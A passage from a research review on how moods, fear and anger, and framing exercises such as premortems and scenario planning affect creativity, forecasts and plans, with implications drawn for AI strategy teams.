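The next experiment also failed to provide clear support for the flexibility route. In it, 179 students rated how well unusual examples fit a category, such as a camel as a vehicle, with higher ratings taken as a sign of flexible thinking. Students in activated moods gave higher ratings, but there was no reliable sign that this depended on whether the mood was pleasant.

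The third experiment, in which 90 students tried to recognise objects in fragmented pictures, fits the model better. Students who took longer recognised more objects when they were in activated bad moods, while quicker students did better in activated good moods. But frightened students recognised an average of 6.70 of the nine objects, close to the neutral group's 6.67, while angry students recognised 7.36. These gaps mean little with about ten students per mood. Still, the brainstorming result for persistence came entirely from anger, and the research on risk judgements is good reason not to treat anger and fear as interchangeable.

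### When a focus on avoiding losses helps

Whether the danger has passed may explain much of the disagreement about fear. In *When prevention promotes creativity*, Baas and colleagues (2011) predicted that people who are still trying to avoid a loss stay activated, and so are about as creative as people pursuing a gain. They also predicted that people who have avoided the loss feel relieved and become less activated, and so less creative. Three studies of insight problems and one of original ideas supported these predictions.

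This work bears more directly on framing than most mood research does, because "prevent this disaster" gives a team a loss-avoiding goal whether or not anyone feels afraid. If the result carries over, a fearful frame would not make a team less original while the danger remains, as dangers in AI strategy usually do. The team's originality would be at risk after it had agreed on a safeguard and started to relax.

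But *Competitive mindsets, creativity, and the role of regulatory focus* found that a focus on responsibilities, which is loss-avoiding, reduced people's later creativity. In the 2008 meta-analysis, fear was also associated with lower creativity on average. Four studies by the people who proposed the dual pathway model aren't enough to overturn that average, but they suggest a reason results for loss-avoiding states vary so much.

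### Has the effect held up?

Reviewers still accept that happy moods help a little, but they now focus less on a single average effect. Rösemeier, Hu and Nijstad (2025), in *Toward a dynamic social process view*, examined 294 studies published since 2008 and concluded that the effect depends on the particular feeling and the part of the creative process it acts on. Activation still seems important. In a dissertation that combines a meta-analysis with an experiment, Pinkow found that both praise and criticism could increase people's later creativity, and that feedback helped more when people's reactions to it were more activated.

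Anger has also been linked to creativity. *The relationship between anger and creative performance* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 28 studies with 2,413 participants. According to PsyPost's *Is anger the secret fuel for your next big idea?*, angry people were slightly more creative on average than people in a neutral mood. The link was stronger when researchers made people angry by asking them to imagine something, and when the task called for malevolent creativity, which means finding original ways to do harm. Anger might therefore help a team whose job is to imagine how criminals could misuse an AI system, but this is a weak reason to make the rest of the organisation angry.

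None of this evidence comes from a large preregistered replication comparing good and neutral moods, like the one Lu and colleagues ran for temperament and risk judgements. A new meta-analysis was under way in October 2024, when its organisers posted a *Call for Unpublished Studies on Affect and Creativity for Meta-Analysis* (2024). Researchers are more likely to publish experiments in which mood made a difference, so including unpublished ones may well reduce the .15 estimate.

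### From eight minutes to several months

The brainstorm about teaching is probably the closest of these tasks to strategy work. The students knew the problem firsthand, and the researchers told them that the teaching staff wanted their suggestions. But the brainstorm lasted only eight minutes. Creativity is usually defined as originality plus usefulness, and the coders rated only originality. A strategy team works for months, through many moods, and has to drop most of its ideas and work out the details of the rest.

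Studies of employees cover real work over longer periods, and they seem to favour good moods more strongly. Cebrián and Ramos-Villagrasa (2026), in *Personal correlates of creative performance*, report an average correlation of .31 between good feelings and creative performance at work, or about 10% of the variation in performance. However, 60 of the 82 studies in their review measured everything at one point in time, so people may have been cheerful because their ideas had succeeded. Nearly all the studies also relied on ratings by supervisors or by the employees themselves, and supervisors may overrate cheerful people.

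Diaries can partly separate cause from effect. In one project, 222 employees in seven companies rated their mood and described something that had happened that day at the end of each working day, for 19 weeks on average. They were developing products and processes or solving clients' problems, which is much more like strategy work than listing uses for a brick. Coders searched the 11,471 entries for creative thoughts, such as a new idea or an unusual solution, and found only 364.

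Creative thoughts were slightly more common on happier days. When mood was one standard deviation higher, creative thought was 0.044 standard deviations higher that day and 0.020 higher the next day. The next-day link remained after the researchers controlled for the next day's mood, which suggests that good moods contribute to ideas. Ideas also improved moods. Of the 71 entries that mentioned an immediate emotional reaction to a creative thought, 61 described a pleasant one.

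In the diaries, fear, sadness and anger were all associated with less creative thought on the same day. The laboratory result for anger was the opposite, perhaps because the anger had a different source. The students recalled an old grievance before an unrelated task, whereas some of the employees were angry because colleagues had just rejected or ignored their ideas. A strategist's anger or fear about AI also comes from the work itself, so the diary findings may apply better to strategists.

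Bledow, Rosing and Frese argue in *A Dynamic Perspective on Affect and Creativity* that people are most creative when a bad mood gives way to a good one. They found support for this among 102 employees and in an experiment with 80 students. This would favor a workshop that begins with dangers and ends with hopes. But the diaries showed no such benefit in 1,527 cases where a bad day was followed by a better one. The diary keepers rated their mood only once a day, so a shift within a single meeting could still help.

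Strategists also work in groups, where a shared mood may act differently. *The Flexible Impact of Shared Affect on Creativity in Idea-Generation Groups* (2026) describes two experiments with 166 groups of three. The effect of a shared good or bad mood on creativity depended on whether the group focused on the big picture or on details, so the same mood might help a team at one stage of a project and hinder it at another.

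Nearly all of this research measures how people come up with ideas. De Dreu, Nijstad and Baas (2023), in *Human Creativity*, say it is an open question how people and groups get from having ideas to carrying them out. AI strategists do much of their work between those two stages, deciding which few proposals deserve money and political effort.

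## Does imagining success or failure change what planners notice?

Planners' moods seem to change their forecasts and ideas only slightly, but an organisation can also change the instructions it gives them. It can ask a team to explain how a plan succeeded or failed, or to list the plan's good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. Researchers have tested instructions like these by giving people the same kind of task and changing only the future they had to imagine.

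### Worst cases that people write and then ignore

People tend to predict that their own projects will go better or faster than similar projects have gone, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. An obvious remedy is to have them imagine things going wrong. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) tested this in five experiments, reported in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*.

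In the first study, 81 students each picked an assignment due within three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to describe a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for completing it. Each student then gave the date they would finish if the scenario came true and the date they really expected to finish. The researchers telephoned the students a few days after the deadline to ask when they had finished. The table shows times in days before the deadline, with a minus sign for days after it.

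| | Best case | Realistic | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems mentioned | 0.13 | 0.48 | 5.85 |
| Finish if the scenario came true | 2.37 | 1.43 | −0.74 |
| Final prediction | 1.51 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| Actual finish | −0.50 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Plausibility, rated by the writer (0 to 10) | 7.38 | 8.63 | 4.22 |

The "realistic" scenarios resembled best cases. Students who wrote worst cases thought of nearly six problems each, but this made no detectable difference to their final predictions. They estimated that in the worst case they would finish most of a day late, but predicted they would actually finish more than a day early. Nobody in any group expected to miss the deadline, but 20% did.

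The worst-case scenarios were not reliably more accurate than the others. They were too pessimistic by 0.85 days on average, while the realistic scenarios were too optimistic by 1.11 days and the best cases by 2.87. Newby-Clark and colleagues found no significant difference between the sizes of these errors, but each group had fewer than 30 students, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

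Pessimistic scenarios were more accurate in the next two experiments, but writing them did not improve students' predictions. In one experiment, students wrote a scenario, then a second in case the first did not happen, then a third in case neither did. The third scenarios implied finishing 0.94 days before the deadline on average, and the students finished 0.98 days before it. But they rated these scenarios only 3 out of 10 for plausibility, and their final predictions averaged 1.79 days before the deadline, close to what their first scenarios implied. In the other experiment, students wrote a best and a worst case, in either order. The worst cases were again closer to the truth, and the students' final predictions were again no more accurate than those of students who had written no scenarios.

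One possible reason is that people find worst cases far-fetched and reject them. To test this, Newby-Clark and colleagues asked 98 students to write about completing their tax returns, and told some to write believable disasters and others unbelievable ones. The believable disasters had no more effect on predictions than the unbelievable ones. But students who wrote a believable happy scenario expected to finish about a week earlier than those who wrote an unbelievable one.

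In the last experiment, each of 98 new students read one of these tax scenarios and predicted when its writer would finish. These observers did use the pessimistic scenarios, but relied on them too much. Those who read an optimistic scenario predicted a finish about 20 days before the deadline, but the writers finished about 11 days before it. Those who read a pessimistic scenario predicted 6 days, but the writers finished about 13 days before the deadline. The observers had also read the writers' instructions, so they knew the researchers had told the writers to be optimistic or pessimistic.

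Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people are motivated to disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own work. The people writing the essays also knew more about their own circumstances than the observers did, which could explain some of the difference. Perceived control may also matter. In two older studies that Newby-Clark and colleagues discuss, imagining an unwelcome election result or a failed job search did change people's forecasts, perhaps because people feel they have less control over those outcomes than over finishing an essay on time.

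If these findings carry over to AI strategy, the effect of a frame would depend on whose plan it is. Like the students who wrote the scenarios, an AI company estimating when its own safeguards will be ready might describe a vivid worst case without changing its estimate. A government analyst who reads that worst case might believe it too readily, like the observers. But the experiments tested small tasks done by one person, such as writing an essay or preparing a tax return. They did not test teams, or the formal sets of scenarios that some companies develop.

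Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that students who imagined failure, by listing reasons why they might do badly in a coming exam, overcame both overconfidence and the planning fallacy. Munnich, Ortega and colleagues tried to replicate this and failed, as they reported in a 2018 conference poster, *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*.

The students' final predictions were too early but still informative, because students who predicted an earlier finish tended to finish earlier. This suggests that planners could instead keep the prediction and add the usual delay. Reference class forecasting relies on the same kind of evidence, predicting a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects.

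### The premortem and the 30% claim

The best-known exercise in imagining failure is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), Klein argues that many projects fail because people are reluctant to voice doubts during planning. In a premortem, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out to be polite. They take turns reading out one reason each, beginning with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

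A premortem differs from writing a worst case because the leader declares that the plan has failed. Nobody can then dismiss failure as implausible during the exercise, and the person who explains it isn't being disloyal. Klein describes a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent team member said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers knew of a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it.

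Klein also cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online guide to the technique, people in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein wrongly reports that people became 30% better at giving the correct reasons, and this is probably the most repeated claim about premortems. The finding implies that a team that would normally list ten reasons for failure would list about thirteen, but the three extra reasons could all be worthless.

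The mistake is still common. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a guide to designing machine-learning systems, repeats the claim that people identify reasons correctly 30% more often. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study that used premortems, describes it as a 30% gain in the accuracy of identifying future *outcomes*, which would be a large improvement in forecasting.

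The original finding is also about certainty rather than failure. If imagining a certain event produces more reasons than imagining a possible one, imagining that a plan has certainly succeeded might do the same. Testing whether imagining failure has a special advantage requires comparing it with imagining success, but most premortem studies use a different comparison.

### What premortems do in practice

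*The premortem* summarises a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins in which 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. So people can find more fault with a plan and then regain much of their confidence by proposing repairs. This is reasonable if the repairs would work, but the confidence ratings don't measure whether they would.

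Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), in *How to catch a black swan*, studied the risks people identified, using much more experienced participants. They assigned 101 programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to upgrade a torpedo that exploded only on contact by adding a fuse that would set it off near its target. A panel of senior academics scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique the team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 on both scales, and suggested better changes to the plan.

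The torpedo plan was based on a real project, so the panel could also check the teams' lists against problems that had surprised the original planners. The premortem teams found more of them. This is the best evidence that premortems improve scenario coverage, because it compares the imagined failures with what happened. But with four to six people in each team, there were at most 25 teams, or about a dozen for each technique. The experiment also used only one project. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the work, reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, a more modest result than the technique's reputation suggests. The brainstorming teams were also asked to find risks, so the experiment compared two ways of looking for problems and did not test teams that start by imagining a good outcome.

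A premortem can also improve how people carry out a plan. *Premortem light* (2016), a talk on a short version of the exercise, describes an experiment with 48 officer cadets at Michigan Technological University. Small teams completed six unfamiliar field challenges, using the premortem for half and their usual method of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, they made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often, made fewer errors and took no longer overall. The plans were short, the teams carried them out immediately, and mistakes were easy to see, but few AI strategies have any of these advantages.

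Two further experiments at the same university compared the premortem with another fearful exercise, imagining the worst-case scenario. In the first, 72 members of university organisations evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two exercises produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. In the second, 82 people evaluated a complex and unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the exercises led people to different kinds of reasons. A planner who asks only "what is the worst that could happen?" may therefore miss dangers that asking "why did this fail?" would reveal, so an organisation with enough time could ask both.

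The evidence from longer projects is less encouraging. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, totaling 68 people, through a year of making computer games. Each team held a premortem early in the year, finding on average 17.8 distinct reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among the main reasons. Like the students with their essays, the teams could describe this problem well, but few simplified their designs.

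Organisations that use premortems are more enthusiastic about them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and reported that the technique had greatly improved project teams' ability to identify risks. This evidence comes from real and dangerous work, but the people who provided it had already adopted the technique.

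### Imagined failure compared with imagined success

Two research teams have compared the frames directly. In the conference poster *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) had 53 students evaluate a plan for responding to an email from their university. The email said there might have been a security breach and gave them five days to change their passwords. Some students imagined the plan had failed completely and explained why. Others did a "promortem", in which they imagined it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. All the students rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after.

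Confidence fell significantly more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024). Only the premortem group differed from the control group, so imagining success did not noticeably raise confidence. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the small change in procedure led to better ideas for planning, but their results don't show this. They report only ratings of confidence and of how well the students understood the plan, and they left analysis of the reasons, solutions and forecasts for later studies.

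The other comparison, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), is much larger. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people online. Participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or estimated how many anagrams they could solve. Some then imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Others did the same for a good result, which the researchers called a "preparade". Comparison groups either imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing a prediction. This work was also a poster at first, and later appeared in the Academy of Management's 2022 proceedings.

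People who imagined failure were less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they tended to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, rather than their own skill or effort, and they were no more likely than anyone else to do something about the failure they imagined.

This pattern would be worrying in an AI company. A team that imagines its safety plan has failed might blame a reckless rival, a slow regulator or an unforeseeable breakthrough, and write little about its own weak testing or hurried schedule. Those outside causes could be real. Luck and injuries do decide many basketball games, so a person who blames them for a wrong prediction isn't necessarily biased. But people gave much less weight to outside causes when they imagined success, which is a reason to suspect bias. A company could guard against this by asking for at least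 one cause of failure that was its own fault, though nobody in these studies tested that instruction.

The drop in confidence is also less clearly good than advocates of the premortem assume. Like the shift that fear causes in risk estimates, it makes people more accurate only if they were already clearly overconfident. Many project planners are overconfident, so a premortem will probably help them, but a group that already expects its plan to fail may not become better calibrated by imagining failure again.

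Klein could fairly object that neither comparison tests his main argument, which is that premortems let people voice doubts they are hiding from colleagues. People predicting basketball games alone at a computer, or students who have just read an invented plan, have no reason to hide their doubts. In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues did find that premortems affected confidence about equally whether people worked alone or in groups. But that study was small, used the same password plan, and could not recreate the pressure to stay quiet in a company whose leaders are committed to a project. The torpedo and cadet experiments, which used teams, had better results than the online studies. Nobody has yet compared imagined failure with imagined success in a real organisation where speaking up is risky.

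### From predicted outcomes to a finished plan

Confidence and lists of reasons matter only if they lead to better plans. Three theses come closer to measuring that effect. Their participants predicted good or bad outcomes of their own ideas and then wrote a full plan, much as a strategist does.

In a doctoral dissertation, *Taking the Good with the Bad*, McIntosh (2018) asked 275 students to act as consultants designing a new restaurant. They proposed up to eight ideas and predicted the good outcomes of each, the bad outcomes, or both. They then evaluated the ideas and wrote a final plan of two to three pages. Trained judges who did not know which instructions each student had received rated every stage from 1 to 5. McIntosh, Mulhearn and Mumford (2021) published the study in a journal.

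| Judges' average rating | Good outcomes only | Bad outcomes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the predictions | 2.94 | 3.03 | 3.44 |
| Extensiveness of the predictions | 2.90 | 3.04 | 3.39 |
| Range of factors in evaluating ideas | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Depth in evaluating ideas | 2.92 | 2.97 | 3.13 |
| Elegance of the final plan | 2.64 | 2.81 | 2.91 |

The students who considered both kinds of outcome did best on every measure in the table, and the other two groups differed little. Some of this advantage comes from the instructions. The judges rated predictions as more extensive if they covered a wide range of outcomes, which favored students who had to cover both good and bad ones. The ratings of how students evaluated their ideas are more convincing, because by then everyone had the same choice of what to discuss.

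However, the instructions had no detectable overall effect on the quality or originality of the final plans, although elegance (how concise and well arranged a plan is) did improve. This is disappointing for anyone who expects better framing to produce better strategy, particularly because students who made more extensive predictions did write better plans (r = 0.41 for quality). Some of that correlation is probably due to able students being good at both tasks. Fuller predictions may also improve plans, but by too little for a study of this size to detect.

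*Reflecting on the Past and Looking Towards the Future* (Mulhearn, 2018), another doctoral dissertation from the same university, reports the most favorable result for hopeful framing. In the study, 266 students planned how a clothing company should enter a new market. They studied the strengths or weaknesses of two companies, outlined a plan, predicted either its good or its bad outcomes, and then wrote the final version. Students who predicted good outcomes looked further ahead than those who predicted bad ones (2.99 against 2.61 on a five-point scale). Their predictions were also slightly more extensive, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Mulhearn suggests that dwelling on failure feels threatening, while imagining good outcomes lets people consider opportunities.

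A longer horizon would be useful in AI strategy, where many of the important consequences are years away. In the other half of Mulhearn's experiment, students who had studied the companies' weaknesses looked further ahead and made more extensive predictions than students who had studied their strengths. Students who studied weaknesses and then predicted good outcomes looked furthest ahead, and those who studied strengths and then predicted bad outcomes looked least far, although there was only weak evidence that the two instructions interact. Workshop participants could copy this by examining what is wrong with present arrangements before asking what a good result would look like. But again, none of the instructions detectably changed the quality, originality or elegance of the final plans.

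The third thesis, Linhardt's *Fail to Plan, Plan to Fail* (2023), did find a difference in the plans. In it, 146 people predicted outcomes of a creative idea and then planned how to put it into practice. Considering both good and bad outcomes made their predictions more extensive, while considering only good ones made them less extensive. People who considered only good outcomes also wrote less extensive plans and paid less attention to competitors and obstacles in their predictions.

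| Study | Whose predictions were fullest? | Did the final plan change? |
|---|---|---|
| McIntosh | People who considered both kinds of outcome | More elegant with both; quality and originality about the same |
| Mulhearn | People who considered good outcomes, by a small and uncertain margin; nobody had to consider both | No |
| Linhardt | People who considered both kinds of outcome | Less extensive with good outcomes only |

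The studies have mixed results on whether it is better to start by imagining only good outcomes or only bad ones, and the differences are small enough that the answer may depend on the task. Students planning to enter a market may find more to say about opportunities than students whose idea already has obvious rivals. Two studies included an instruction to imagine both good and bad outcomes, and in each it produced the fullest predictions.

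The omission that Linhardt found could hurt an AI company preparing to release a new system. A team that predicts only benefits might pay too little attention to rival developers, regulators and people who want to misuse the system. The company can reduce that risk by asking the team to predict harms as well, which it can do without frightening anyone.

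## Does the mood of a scenario workshop shape its scenarios?

Organisations that plan decades ahead often describe several different futures and test their plans against each. This method is called scenario planning, and the oil company Shell made it famous.

Facilitators run scenario workshops in different ways, but in a common version, a team first reads about the organisation and agrees on its goals and a time span. The members list driving forces, meaning anything that could affect whether the organisation reaches those goals, and link them into clusters of causes and effects. They then rate each cluster by how much it would matter and how predictable it is. The team builds a few contrasting stories from the clusters that matter a lot and are hard to predict, and tests its strategy against each story.

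For an AI company, the main uncertainties might be how fast AI improves and whether governments cooperate in regulating it. Combining fast or slow progress with cooperation or rivalry gives four futures. Building one enormous data centre might work very well in one of them and badly in the other three, while renting computing power might work tolerably in all four.

Every step after the first draws on what the team read at the start, so a briefing that opens with accidents and lawsuits could lead to different scenarios than one that opens with record sales.

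### Two briefings about the same organisation

The closest evidence comes from Crawford's (2021) doctoral thesis, *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*. Participants read a short briefing about a university, a zoo or a confectionery company, then did one step of a scenario workshop. Each person received either a threatening or a calm version at random. Both versions gave the organisation the same goals and five years to reach them. The threatening version described problems such as falling sales and strong competitors, while the calm one described business as usual and chances to expand. The briefings mixed real and invented details, and the confectionery company was fictional.

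About nine in ten participants were MBA students at the University of Strathclyde's business school, in Britain or the United Arab Emirates. Most had worked in professional jobs, many in oil and gas, so they resemble the managers who attend real workshops more than most volunteers do.

The experiments do not isolate framing, because the facts differed between the versions. In the threatening version about the university, for example, departments were closing and enrolment was falling. People who read that should expect a different future, so different answers need not reflect bias. Crawford also did not measure how participants felt. In a preliminary test, experienced professionals who read a threatening version thought the organisation was less likely to reach its goals and its staff were more stressed. This shows that they noticed the threat, but they may have felt calm about it.

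Crawford also tried four formats of the briefing on 194 people and kept the one that reliably changed how many ideas they had. The results therefore suggest what a carefully designed slant can do, and an ordinary briefing may have a smaller effect.

### Fewer ideas, or more?

The table gives averages for the main tasks.

| Task | Threatening briefing | Calm briefing | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
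| Driving forces listed, working alone (zoo) | 8.44 | 11.77 | Yes |
| Driving forces listed before a group discussion (confectionery company) | 13.40 | 10.65 | Yes |
| Causal links drawn, using ideas from both briefings (zoo) | 58.33 | 66.37 | No |
| Causal links drawn, using ideas from one's own briefing (zoo) | 43.33 | 60.61 | Yes |
| Share of clusters rated high-impact (university) | 63% | 59% | No |

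The threatening briefing had opposite effects in the first two rows. People who thought about the zoo and expected to work alone listed about three fewer driving forces after it. People who thought about the confectionery company and knew they would discuss their ideas with a group the next day listed about three more. Each gap is around half a standard deviation, and both disappeared when Crawford combined the two sets of answers.

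Crawford attributes the reversal to people expecting to justify their ideas to colleagues. This is plausible, but the two sets of people also read about different organisations, and only the zoo study included people in the Emirates, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Crawford compared the range of ideas by sorting the driving forces into ten categories, from technology to religion, plus one for everything else. In the zoo study, the group that read each briefing collectively covered every category, and the proportions were similar across groups. The threatening briefing made the lists shorter but not noticeably narrower, which is mildly reassuring, since the mood experiments linked fear to less flexible thinking. In the confectionery study, the proportions differed somewhat, and nobody who read the threatening briefing mentioned religion.

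Such broad categories could still hide important differences. For example, only people who had read a calm briefing mentioned war or terrorism, although one might expect a threatening briefing to prompt this.

The most practical result comes from the group discussions. Crawford told some groups to challenge every idea and others to work towards consensus, then counted the new driving forces people added.

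| Briefing | Added when seeking consensus | Added when challenging ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 0.26 | 2.55 |
| Calm | 1.76 | 2.71 |

After a threatening briefing, people in the consensus groups added almost nothing, while those in the arguing groups added nearly as much as their counterparts who had a calm briefing. So if threat does make a team reluctant to look further, changing the rules of discussion may help more than giving a more cheerful briefing. But the study had only about 20 groups, and just 17 people had both a calm briefing and the consensus rules. The analysis also treats each person as a separate case, although members of a group heard the same arguments, so the results look more certain than they are.

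Participants' confidence that they had found all the relevant driving forces did not differ reliably between briefings, and it rose after the discussions whichever version they had read. A team's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a slanted briefing has affected its work.

### From ideas to scenarios

Participants then drew arrows from causes to effects among 40 driving forces. Some worked with a mixture of ideas from both briefing groups. Among these participants, those who had read the threatening briefing drew somewhat fewer arrows, but the difference could be due to chance.

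The gap was much larger, at about one standard deviation, among participants who worked only with ideas from people who had read the same version as they had. Those with the threatening version also left an average of 15 of the 40 driving forces unconnected, compared with 8 for those with the calm version. Real teams usually work with their own ideas, so if this result holds, a slant could grow as a workshop goes on. Bringing in people who started with different information might limit it. However, the result comes from only 33 people, and the two groups had different lists, so one list may have been harder to connect.

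In a further study, in spring 2018, people rated ten clusters of driving forces for impact and predictability. The briefing made no reliable difference to the ratings. Both groups rated politics, which included Brexit, as important and hard to predict. On average, people given the threatening briefing also rated resources and economics this way, while those given the calm one rated a cluster of miscellaneous items this way. Planners build scenarios from the important, hard-to-predict clusters, so even small changes in the ratings could change which scenarios they write. But these differences may be due to chance, and worrying about resources is a sensible response to a briefing about a shrinking university.

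Nobody in these experiments wrote a scenario. Crawford recruited new people for each step, so it is unclear how much of an initial slant would survive into the finished stories. The experiments measured parts of quality, such as the number, range and novelty of ideas, but not whether the ideas were useful or right. They also had no neutral briefing, so a difference between the two versions could mean that threat lowered people's performance or that good news raised it.

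### Slanting a briefing on purpose

In a conference talk, *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning*, Crawford (2023) draws bolder conclusions from nine studies on three continents with managers, executives and postgraduates. Crawford writes in the abstract, which gives no figures, that a slanted view of the business environment can "dramatically alter" how people see the future. Crawford adds that the effects may be consistent enough for facilitators to exploit deliberately, which Crawford calls "facilitated nudging" and credits to Crawford and Wright (2024). For instance, a facilitator might give a complacent team a threatening briefing so that it searches harder for problems.

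The thesis results are a reason for caution about this. Threat reduced the number of ideas in one study and increased it in another, so a facilitator could not be sure of its effect. Participants who don't know about a slant also can't correct for it. The thesis recommends the safer approach of using both material that presents the organisation's situation as threatening and material that presents it as calm. None of the experiments described above tested a mixed briefing, but using one doesn't require predicting whether threat will increase or reduce the number of ideas.

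### Do several scenarios correct a slanted start?

In older research that Crawford reviews, Bradfield (2008) found that workshop groups new to scenario planning wrote variations on a course of events that people already widely expected. The groups resisted the facilitator's suggestions to consider more extreme outcomes, and their early ideas dominated the rest of the work. A set of such variations has poor scenario coverage, which gives some reason to doubt advocates' hope that writing several futures will free planners from the one they had in mind at the start.

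Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, tested the method on experts. At three workshops, executives and government planners assessed investments in American freight transport, such as highways and ports, for the next 30 years. In the morning, each expert's group judged the investments against one scenario. In the afternoon, everyone saw the results from all the scenarios and discussed which investments were useful in most of them and wasteful in none.

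The morning session shows how strongly a single scenario can influence people's judgements. At the second workshop, experts changed 71% of their judgements after working with one scenario. When a group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable. When it had found the investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable. The experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful, so part of this pattern is their judgements being consistent with their votes. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements.

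The experts' average confidence was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% at the end of the day, even though most individual judgements had changed. At the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. The least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50% of choices, while a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

A shift towards flexibility makes sense for people who have just seen how different the future could be. But the workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect. Flexibility can also be the wrong choice when, for example, a bridge needs repair now, and Phadnis and colleagues suggest that such urgent needs may be why half of the choices still favoured specific projects. They do not report how the experts' answers after one scenario compared with their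 answers after several, which would show whether seeing more scenarios undid the influence of the first.

Meissner and Wulf (2013) offer more direct support in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the bias caused by framing. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, although Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated this quality themselves. According to Crawford, the full process reduced the bias more than a partial one, which may have done no better than no planning exercise at all. An organisation that shortens the method could therefore lose this benefit. The result also concerns differences in wording, so if a briefing leaves out relevant facts, the team may need new information as well as more scenarios.

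Researchers disagree about whether scenarios raise or lower confidence. Schoemaker (1993) had MBA students spend a week writing scenarios about issues from their own work or home lives. According to Phadnis and colleagues, the students then gave wider ranges around their forecasts, meaning they had become less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave psychology students less than 45 minutes with short scenarios about subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate, and these students became more confident than a control group.

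The experiments differed in so many ways that either result could be right for its own setting. Crawford adds that Schoemaker's students became less uncertain when they wrote extreme high and low scenarios, apparently because they found the extremes hard to believe. Similarly, the students in the last section wrote worst cases for their essays and then ignored them. Kuhn and Sniezek's students, by contrast, became more uncertain after reading high and low scenarios. People can feel surer of their best guess and still give a wider range around it, which may partly explain the conflicting results. Planners can't assume that a set of scenarios will correct overconfidence.

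Scenarios may be better at helping people abandon a strategy that has stopped working. In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), people played a business simulation in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Players who imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy, much as the most certain transport experts changed their minds least. An AI company whose approach has worked for years may therefore benefit least from such an exercise when it needs to change course. Unlike the players, though, real planners are sometimes right to keep the old strategy.

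### Checking scenarios against events

None of these researchers checked whether the scenarios later proved useful or complete. Usefulness is hard to judge because, as Phadnis and colleagues explain, many other things affect a decision's outcome, so success doesn't show that the planning was good.

Completeness is easier to check. Crawford's zoo participants were looking five years ahead from 2015 or later, a period that included the Covid-19 pandemic, which closed zoos in 2020. Someone could count how many people with each briefing listed an outbreak of disease. One event would not settle whether threat helps planners anticipate real dangers, but someone could also compare the lists with everything else that happened to zoos in those years.

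## What happens to organisations that see a change as a threat?

An organisation can see a change as a threat for years, much longer than the day that a slanted briefing may affect a workshop. Over those years it has to decide how much to spend on the problem, who will be in charge and whether to try anything new. Management researchers have studied such decisions for more than four decades, often in companies facing a new technology.

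Much of this work starts from the threat-rigidity hypothesis, which Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed in 1981. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, an online summary of their paper, the hypothesis holds that when vital interests are threatened, people narrow their attention and use fewer sources of information, and fewer people, higher in the hierarchy, make the decisions. Both effects push people towards the response they have practised most, whether or not it suits the new danger.

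Staw and colleagues expected this pattern in individuals, groups and organisations. For example, when worried, an analyst might keep rereading the same two sources, a team might stop listening to its one dissenter, and a company might require its chief executive to approve every experiment.

Staw and colleagues built the hypothesis by reviewing existing research and collected no new data. For individuals, they relied largely on stress experiments from the 1940s and 1950s, for groups on studies of cohesion and conformity, and for organisations on studies of crises and cutbacks. Researchers in these areas used "threat" and "control" in overlapping but different senses, and Staw and colleagues admitted that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked.

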